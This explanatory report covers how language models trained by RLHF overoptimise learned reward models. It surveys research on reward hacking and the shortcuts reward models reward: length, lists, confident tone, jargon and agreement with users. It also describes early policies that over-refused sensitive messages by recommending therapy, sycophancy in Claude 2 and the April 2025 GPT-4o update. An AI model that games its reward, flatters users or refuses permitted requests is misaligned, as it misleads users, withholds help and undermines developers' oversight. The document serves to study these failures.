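Earlier in the project, combining helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward led many policies to answer any remotely sensitive message by recommending therapy or professional help. The researchers think refusing was an easy way to get a high harmlessness score, while helpfulness took longer to learn. In the harmfulness task, workers had only picked the worse response, so the data showed what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looked like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

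Bai and colleagues weighted the KL penalty by a β of 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. With β this small, one extra point of reward would multiply a response's probability under the optimal policy by e^1000 before renormalising, but training ended long before the policy reached that optimum. The amount of training and the size of the updates can limit how far a policy moves much more than β does.

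They also found that, for much of training, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. When the policy's probabilities change slightly, the average reward changes in proportion, but the KL divergence grows with roughly the square of that change. In the two-response example from the start of the report, raising the long response's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 instead of 0.6 gives four times the gain in reward but about 18 times the KL divergence (0.37 against 0.02). Developers can use this pattern to estimate how much further a policy would have to move to reach a given predicted reward, though not whether people would agree with the prediction.

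### Training on ratings: feedback for story writers

The early assistants learned from comparisons. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, September 2026) covers the whole process from ratings to a trained policy. Stahl and colleagues trained language models to comment on short stories. They wanted feedback that identified the story's biggest problem (priority), applied only to that story (specificity), and would improve the story if the writer followed it (actionability).

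An earlier project had collected human ratings of 1,920 pieces of feedback from eight language models. Stahl and colleagues used these ratings to train three small reward models by regression, one for each quality. On held-out feedback, the predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.54 for priority, 0.87 for specificity and 0.65 for actionability. The reward was the average of the three predictions, each limited to a range from 0 to 1.

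They then trained three policies with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. They used 908 training stories from each of three collections. The policy wrote eight pieces of feedback on each story, and β was 0.002. A run took 16 to 22 hours on four graphics processors. The training itself didn't require people to write example feedback or rate anything new.

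Five native English speakers with writing or editing experience then rated 600 pieces of feedback from 1 to 5. All of them rated every piece, with modest agreement (α = 0.31). The trained policies in this part of the study were versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Source of the feedback | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before training | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
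| Gemma trained on all three rewards | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma trained on actionability only | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

Both trained versions were significantly better overall than the original, but the predicted ratings exaggerated the improvement from training on all three rewards. Across the three collections, Gemma's average predicted priority rose from 0.67 to 0.87, while the human rating for priority barely changed. The version trained only on actionability had a lower predicted priority (0.83), yet people gave it the highest priority rating in the study. The priority model was the least accurate of the three, so including it in the reward may have made the results worse overall.

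The reward models also predicted these new human ratings less well than the held-out ones, with correlations of 0.35, 0.53 and 0.42. Some of the feedback came from policies trained to score highly, and different people rated it, so either change could explain the drop. The reward models still did somewhat better than a panel of three large language models asked to judge the feedback. Their correlation with human ratings of overall quality was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for the panel.

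Results for another policy also suggest caution. With the more open of two prompts, training raised the average predicted rating of Llama 3.1 8B's feedback in all three collections, but the panel of language models ranked the feedback slightly lower in each. Nobody collected human ratings for this policy. The reward also included no check on whether the feedback got the story's facts right.

### Where learned rewards are still in use

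Developers now combine learned rewards with verifiable ones, which they often use for mathematics and code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on verifiable rewards as keeping the objective of RLHF but replacing the reward model. The sampling, advantages and updates work the same way.

An automatic check avoids the central weakness of a learned judge, which can be "flattered, padded, and fooled" (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). In an influential 2025 decision, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with rules that checked the accuracy and format of answers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the company used no neural reward model because of the risk of reward hacking in large-scale training. DeepSeek also tried reward models that score each step of the reasoning, but gave them up because it was hard to define a step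 or tell whether one was correct, and because these models were also open to reward hacking.

A check for correctness still leaves choices about style and length, and many requests have no correct answer. *Rufus-Air*, published in September 2026, shows how one developer divides the work. After imitation, training runs through these stages:

| Stage | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, then coding | Automatic checks |
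| Following instructions | A list of requirements, checked by code or a language model |
| Using software tools | Code that checks the final state of a database |
| Working as a coding agent | The task's own tests |
| Searching the web | A language model that compares the answer with the known one |
| Open-ended quality | A learned reward model |

The learned reward model comes last so that the policy spends less time training against a reward it could exploit. It is used to make answers concise, helpful and harmless. During the earlier stages, answers had grown longer without becoming correspondingly more useful, and none of those stages checked for harmful or incoherent text.

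DeepSeek no longer uses conventional reward models that output a single number, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes its open-weight V4 models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters. It uses rules and tests where they work, and otherwise a generative reward model, which writes out a judgement guided by a list of criteria. The policy itself serves as the generative reward model, and DeepSeek trains it to judge as well as to respond. The company says this takes only a small set of human annotations. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that scoring open-ended tasks against such criteria makes training depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

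Verifiable rewards have replaced learned judgement where software can check the result, but developers still use some form of it for open-ended requests. The two technical reports differ on whether that judgement should come from a separate model that outputs a number. They record what developers chose, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the alternatives.

Less is public about leading commercial models. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites reinforcement learning as part of the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but that alone does not show how much of the reward came from a learned model. The production chat model in *CharacterFlywheel* is a clearer commercial case because a learned reward model guides its reinforcement learning.

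The survey also compares 14 software frameworks for training language models with reinforcement learning. Eight have dedicated tools for managing automatic checks, such as tools that make sure tests run reliably, but none has dedicated tools for calibrating learned evaluators' scores, tracking their uncertainty, or otherwise managing them. Developers can still use these frameworks to train against learned rewards, but they have to build those safeguards themselves.

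## What happens when the predicted rating is pushed too high?

In the example with three possible responses, the reward model predicted ratings of 4 for A, 2 for B and 5 for C. Suppose their true qualities are 4, 2 and 1. The reward model is then exactly right about A and B but badly wrong about C, which the reference policy writes only 1% of the time. The table shows the best policy for several values of β, the weight on the KL penalty:

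| β | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Mean predicted rating | Mean true quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 3.03 | 2.99 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 3.82 | 3.64 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 4.10 | 3.59 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 4.52 | 2.43 | 2.04 |
| Almost 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.61 |

The predicted rating rises steadily down the table, but true quality peaks at about 3.68, when β is near 0.75, and by β = 0.25 it is lower than before training. This fall in true quality while the predicted rating keeps rising is called overoptimisation.

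At first, the policy mostly moves probability from B to A, which raises both the predicted rating and the true quality. Once B has almost disappeared, the only way to raise the predicted rating is to replace A with C. Each replacement raises the predicted rating by 1 point and lowers the true quality by 3 points.

C starts out 50 times rarer than A, but that handicap is fixed, while the effect of its higher rating grows exponentially as β falls:

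chance of C ÷ chance of A = 0.02 × e^(1/β).

With β = 1, the exponential is 2.7 and C stays rare. With β = 0.25, the exponential is 55, enough to make C more common than A. Making the overrated response rarer at the start helps little. If C had started at one in a million, it would still overtake A once β fell to about 0.08.

### A reward model in place of people

Having people measure true quality throughout training would be too expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true reward.

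The gold model labelled pairs of responses to the same prompt, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept 10% for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and recorded how the proxy and the gold model scored the policy's responses.

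One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy rated "A sponge" highest of 10 responses, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. It rated a description of a tornado highest of 100, with scores of 0.90 and −0.34. The response it rated highest of 30,000 was about potholes. That response had a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge's, so the gold model's scores can be wrong too.

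### The two fitted curves

Individual prompts like this one are erratic, but averages over many prompts followed smooth curves. Gao and colleagues wrote them in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

The gold reward is measured relative to the starting policy's average. a and b are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a describes how much the policy gains early on, and b describes how quickly further optimisation erodes that gain. The two formulas are easy to mix up. For example, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, gives the best-of-n form for both methods.

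Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. The gold reward is 0.75 at a KL divergence of 1 and peaks at 1.0 at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 responses per prompt. It then falls to 0.75 at a KL divergence of 9 and to zero at 16. The gain always disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak with the best-of-n formula, and at about 7.4 times with the formula for reinforcement learning.

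The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small changes to the policy, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

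### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave a higher peak in gold reward. In reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for every proxy size, while b fell steadily as the proxies grew. A larger proxy therefore barely changed the early gains but let the policy go further before the gold reward fell.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. One pass over 8,000 comparisons gave a clear improvement, while four passes over 2,000 gave none.

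The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The researchers compared only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

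Gao and colleagues trained policies with several weights for the KL penalty, which developers use to prevent overoptimisation. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold reward. It had the same effect as stopping the training early, so a developer could have done as well with no penalty by stopping at the right moment. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits each update, even without a KL penalty.

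KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, probably because many changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' gold reward curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

### Why the true reward falls instead of levelling off

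Random error in the proxy explains why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it falls. Suppose each predicted score is the true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point above average in quality, and error accounts for the other point. Choosing responses with higher and higher scores would still raise true quality, but only by half as much as the score.

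Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better. A policy trained on its scores will then write answers far longer than any in that data, at lengths where adding words has stopped helping. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

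Because a gold model replaces people, the experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but not how well those labels match what people want. The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3, so they may share mistakes that the gold score cannot reveal. The labels also had no random noise, unlike those from human annotators. The policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the researchers caution that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

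### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the formula for the best policy. If that policy depends on the rewards, the rewards can also be worked out from the policy:

reward = β × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) + a constant for each prompt.

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the constant cancels, and adjusts the policy until its implied rewards match the annotators' choices.

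Overoptimisation also occurs in methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisers with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As training moved the models further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. When the penalty was weak, the models were often at their best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

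The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. In these methods the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy may benefit in the same way as a larger proxy. That may be why policy size mattered here, although it hardly mattered in the earlier finding.

Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, the shape used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

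### Repeated rounds of training

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether retraining the reward model on judgements of the latest policy's responses, as Bai and colleagues did, prevents overoptimisation. In each of four rounds, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled responses to 1,000 prompts. The proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million.

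In the first round, the gold score fell below the starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model stayed above that level even at high KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Training the reward model on the data from every round worked best, partly because it provided more comparisons. But using only the newest data, which kept the amount constant, also prevented the collapse seen in the first round, so fresh responses themselves seem to help.

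The original model was the most reliable starting point for each new policy. Policies that started from the previous round's policy kept its faults, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A better reward model could not repair a policy that was already over-optimized, perhaps because the policy's responses had become too uniform for training to find better ones.

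### Evidence from 2026

Newer reward models can be overoptimised too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges that read two stories and name the better one. The gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, learned from Reddit votes and matched them on 79% of new pairs. The smaller judges, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, learned from the gold judge's verdicts. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

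The researchers measured quality with Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses. In one run, a policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 according to the gold judge, then fell to 501. Across eight matched pairs of runs, policies lost an average of 130 points from their peak with reasoning judges and 60 with judges that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on stories written by people, but policies trained with them had the lower peak in seven of the eight pairs. The two kinds of judge were trained in different ways, so the reasoning itself may not have caused these differences.

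Two of the results differ from those of 2022. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, larger policies peaked much earlier:

| Policy size | When the gold rating peaked |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion | Near the end of about 460 steps |
| 4 billion | Around step 320 |
| 8 billion | Around step 130 |

The largest policy also reached the highest peak, so it may have learned both good and bad behavior faster. The two findings could both be right, because this one measured training in steps and the 2022 experiment used KL divergence.

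The penalty's effect also differed. With a judge that gave only verdicts, reducing the penalty weight β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from about 360 to 1,122. Over the length of training tested, a strong penalty mainly kept the policy from improving, so a small β is not harmful in itself.

The gold judge is a model, so its ratings may not match a person's. In one setting, when the policy's gold rating was at its highest, 94% of its stories began with the same line. Another large model compared stories from the two kinds of training and chose those from training with the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

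Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a given amount of data can take a policy. In their mathematical model, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln(number of comparisons) and the KL divergence).

Beyond a certain point, then, moving the policy further can't help without more comparisons, and adding comparisons helps only slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, increasing that number from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%.

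The researchers tested the data part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The square root of the logarithm fitted the peak gold rewards closely and much better than a straight line. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The theory assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent and follow a bell curve. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, so the formula has yet to be tested on a policy trained by reinforcement learning or on human judgements.

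### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on texts similar to its training data. In the three-response example, the reward model would do very well on such a test. Its prediction is exactly right for 99% of the reference policy's responses and 4 points too high for the other 1%, which are all C, so its average error is 0.04 points. At β = 0.25, the policy writes C 52 times as often as the reference policy does, so the average error on its responses is also 52 times as large, about 2.09 points. This is the gap between the predicted rating of 4.52 and the true quality of 2.43.

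Unless a reward model's average error is zero, a policy trained on it can still learn to write overrated responses. If one response in a million is overrated by 4 points, it adds only 0.000004 to the average error. But if that response has the highest predicted rating, the optimal policy will write it almost every time once the KL penalty weight β is small enough.

If no prediction for any possible response were off by more than 0.1, the response with the highest predicted rating could be at most 0.2 worse than the best one, because the reward model could overrate the first by 0.1 and underrate the second by 0.1. But nobody can check every possible response. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It shows that a policy trained on the plain estimate of the reward can fail, even when that estimate approaches the true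 reward as data accumulates. Training on a cautious estimate, which marks down responses for which the data gives little evidence, succeeds if the data covers the right kinds of response.

When the data are comparisons, even a perfect fit may not determine the policy. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses, X, Y and Z. One annotator prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to X, and nobody judges Z. If X and Y start out equally likely, DPO's loss is lowest whenever they remain equally likely. A policy that writes Z almost every time can therefore fit the data as well as one that splits its probability evenly between X and Y. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, infinitely many policies fit the data equally well and give weight to responses that are missing from it. Conflicting comparisons like these can meet those conditions.

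These results show that a policy can go wrong, but training won't necessarily make it do so, because the policy may never write a very rare response during training. InstructGPT's training, for example, had only about a 23% chance of including a particular one-in-a-million response. But many responses can be overrated for the same reason, such as their length, and training can then gradually strengthen the feature they share. In the artificial task that Rafailov and colleagues used to check their argument, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were in none of the training pairs.

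### When a KL penalty cannot help

If the reward model's errors can be extreme enough, a policy can gain a huge predicted reward while barely changing from the model it started as. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose a policy wants to raise its average predicted reward by about 10 points. It can pick a high threshold and raise the chance of exceeding it to 10 divided by the threshold. For example, it could score above 1,000 in 1% of its responses and leave the rest alone. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare such scores were at the start. The table compares a heavy tail, where the starting chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e^−t:

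| Threshold | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, gaining the 10 points always requires a KL divergence of about 10. With the heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. In the last row, the policy exploits an error once in 100,000 responses and otherwise behaves as before, so its true quality has hardly changed. A stronger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the policy can exploit rarer and more extreme errors.

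The proof allows the errors to depend on true quality, but it requires true quality to have a light tail, so that a policy close to the starting policy can't be much better than it. The proof establishes that such a policy exists and scores well under the penalty. Kwa and colleagues do not show that training would find it, and they think a real run would more likely move far from the starting policy.

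Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors have a light tail and are independent of true quality, and if quality has no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exact except for mediocre responses, those with a quality between −1 and 1. For these it makes random errors that average out to zero and have a standard deviation of 2. A response with a true quality of 6 is about a one-in-a-billion event, but mediocre responses score 6 by luck far more often. The highest scores therefore go almost entirely to mediocre responses, even though the reward model has no bias at any level of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a link of this kind between error and quality explains the falling gold rewards of 2022.

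A reward limited to a fixed range, such as 1 to 5, cannot have a heavy tail in this sense, so the model cannot reach extreme rewards while barely changing from its starting point. Overoptimisation can still happen, as it does in the three-response example, where no predicted rating is above 5.

Kwa and colleagues examined whether the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. The scores mostly looked like bell curves, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. The best example they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. It was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, while raising the average score by about 0.02 points. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't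 rule out more extreme errors, and later reward models could behave differently.

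## Which features do reward models mistake for quality?

Reward models often overrate responses for visible features, such as length or a confident tone, because training texts with those features tended to get high ratings.

### How a shortcut forms

Suppose annotators choose the longer of two answers 56% of the time, because the longer answers in the data contain slightly more useful information. Suppose too that the reward model can measure length but can't judge usefulness. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning, which takes a score gap of

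ln(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24.

The trained reward model scores the longer answer slightly higher in every pair, although raters preferred the longer answer in only 56% of the labels.

During reinforcement learning, a policy can lengthen an answer by adding facts or by repeating itself, and this reward model would score both the same. Repetition is easier, so the policy learns to write longer answers without the information that made annotators prefer longer ones. A reward model that could also measure usefulness would give length less weight, but length is much easier to learn from a modest number of labels.

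In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that such shortcuts generally arise because training must reduce many qualities to one score, and the features that are easiest to measure come to dominate it. They also suggest that training favours these features because they are easier for a policy to produce than better reasoning.

### Length

The 56% in the example is close to a real figure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) started from the observation that RLHF often makes responses longer, which earlier researchers had mostly treated as a side effect of PPO. They trained reward models and policies with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to general questions, and Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD needs no annotators because a language model wrote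 both responses in each pair, following instructions to make one better than the other.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and predicted reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
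| Win rate against the original model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the original model, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

In the WebGPT dataset, the human labels slightly favored longer responses, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. Almost none of the gain in reward remained when responses of similar length from before and after reinforcement learning were compared. On the Stack dataset, about half of the gain remained, perhaps because the original responses were already near the length limit.

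For the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to responses near a chosen length. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained on human or synthetic preferences. Language models imitating annotators judged the comparisons and may themselves favour long answers, but length alone didn't determine their judgments. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses from the original model won only 48% of comparisons, although these responses were longer than those from the policy trained on length (141 tokens against 118). The researchers suspect that the KL penalty kept that policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to write more descriptive ones.

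To find the source of the length bias, the researchers tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair. It stayed near zero for most pairs, so the model had learned little from them. When the model was confident, it mostly favored the longer response, whether it was right or wrong. It may therefore have learned to favor length from a small number of easy pairs. Uneven lengths in the data are not the only cause, because on RLCD the correlation between length and reward was still 0.62 after the researchers balanced the lengths.

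Preferring longer answers is sometimes right, since a longer answer can contain more information. In the original HelpSteer ratings, Wang and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.26 between verbosity and helpfulness. To measure a bias toward length, researchers have to change an answer's length without changing its content.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) varied length and four other features of answers. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add a feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared these two versions so that both had been through similar rewriting. They tested four open reward models with about 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same collection of comparisons. For each feature, three people also judged 100 pairs.

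The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. With 100 pairs, each percentage could be off by about 10 points either way, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

### Lists and other formatting

On formatting, by contrast, the reward models and people disagreed on only about 15% of pairs, the lowest figure for any of the five features. The reward models scored the version with more structure, such as a numbered list, higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. The training data already contained this pattern. When only one of two responses had a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time.

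So the reward models had learned a preference that people really have, at least for short factual questions like those in the test. That preference becomes a shortcut when a policy applies it everywhere, such as by using bullet points in a letter of condolence. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite earlier work that found alignment training easily amplifies preferences for lists, emojis and similar markers.

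### Confident tone and technical language

Some of these mistakes originate in the human ratings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of the 1,500 texts from 1 to 5, and another rated how assertive and complex the texts were.

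Rated quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Good answers may sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that a confident tone caused the high ratings. Refusals may also contribute to the correlation with assertiveness, because the instruction to sound unsure raised their share from 3.5% to 24%. Whatever the cause, a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to reward a confident tone. The crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive texts, so their ratings would do little to correct that tendency.

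The evidence that RLHF then makes assistants more assertive is weaker. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than models trained without it. But the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the result preliminary.

Technical language is a clearer example of a feature that can go with quality in the data without causing it. When the researchers checked a sample of the texts themselves, the more complex ones contained fewer factual errors, so a rater who favoured complex language would often have been right. In the comparisons that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one response contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. But when they added jargon to an answer and tried to keep everything else the same, people chose the version with jargon only 20.9%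 of the time, while the reward models scored it higher in 47.5% of pairs.

Vague answers that touch on many points without explaining any of them had a similar advantage. The reward models scored the vaguer version higher in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority on more than half. The researchers judged these pairs themselves because the questions were about language-processing research.

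### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic assistant seeks a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a false claim. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues first checked whether annotators' labels favored agreement with the user. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a model to predict the annotators' choices from these features, and it was 71.3% accurate on new pairs.

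Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which response won. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, the study compared three replies to a user who stated it. The first only said that the claim was wrong, the second also explained why, and the third agreed convincingly. The reward model scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply above the explained correction 45% of the time.

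The 95% figure probably overstates the preference for agreement, because the corrections were short and gave no details. The agreeing replies were also unusually strong, since the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. The 45% figure is more worrying, because both replies gave reasons and the agreeing one was wrong.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the assistant increasingly praised arguments that the user said they liked, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But it was already sycophantic before this training. Using the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model made two kinds of sycophancy less common. Sycophancy fell further when the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation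 given to the reward model.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, and a count of agreeable responses includes those cases. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was sound and how strongly each response agreed with it. On 299 examples, its verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. The table shows how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

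| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual and valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, and contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, and invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public who compare two assistants. For Community Alignment, researchers recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both responses agreed with the user equally.

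The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. A reward model could still learn from those cases that agreement is good in general, and reward it when the user is wrong. Chatbot Arena is an exception, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims. The preference seems to depend a great deal on who votes and what they think they are judging.

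In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose the more agreeable of two answers about 50% of the time, and reward models gave it the higher score slightly less often. But the reward models disagreed with people on about 40% of individual pairs, so they had roughly matched the overall rate without learning when people like agreement. General-purpose language models acting as judges did worse, picking the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time.

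A judge's instructions can also increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a language-model judge favour agreement. They trained models with 3 billion parameters using judges told either to emphasise or to suppress one of these values. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with emphasis than with suppression. When the values were picked at random, emphasis raised the rate for some and lowered it for others.

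Sycophancy also has causes other than rewards. In a separate test of 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, with no further training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and returned users to an earlier version.

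OpenAI gave two explanations within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to steer the model away from sycophancy by changing its training methods and standing instructions.

In its second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, according to the passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI considered the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But adding it weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

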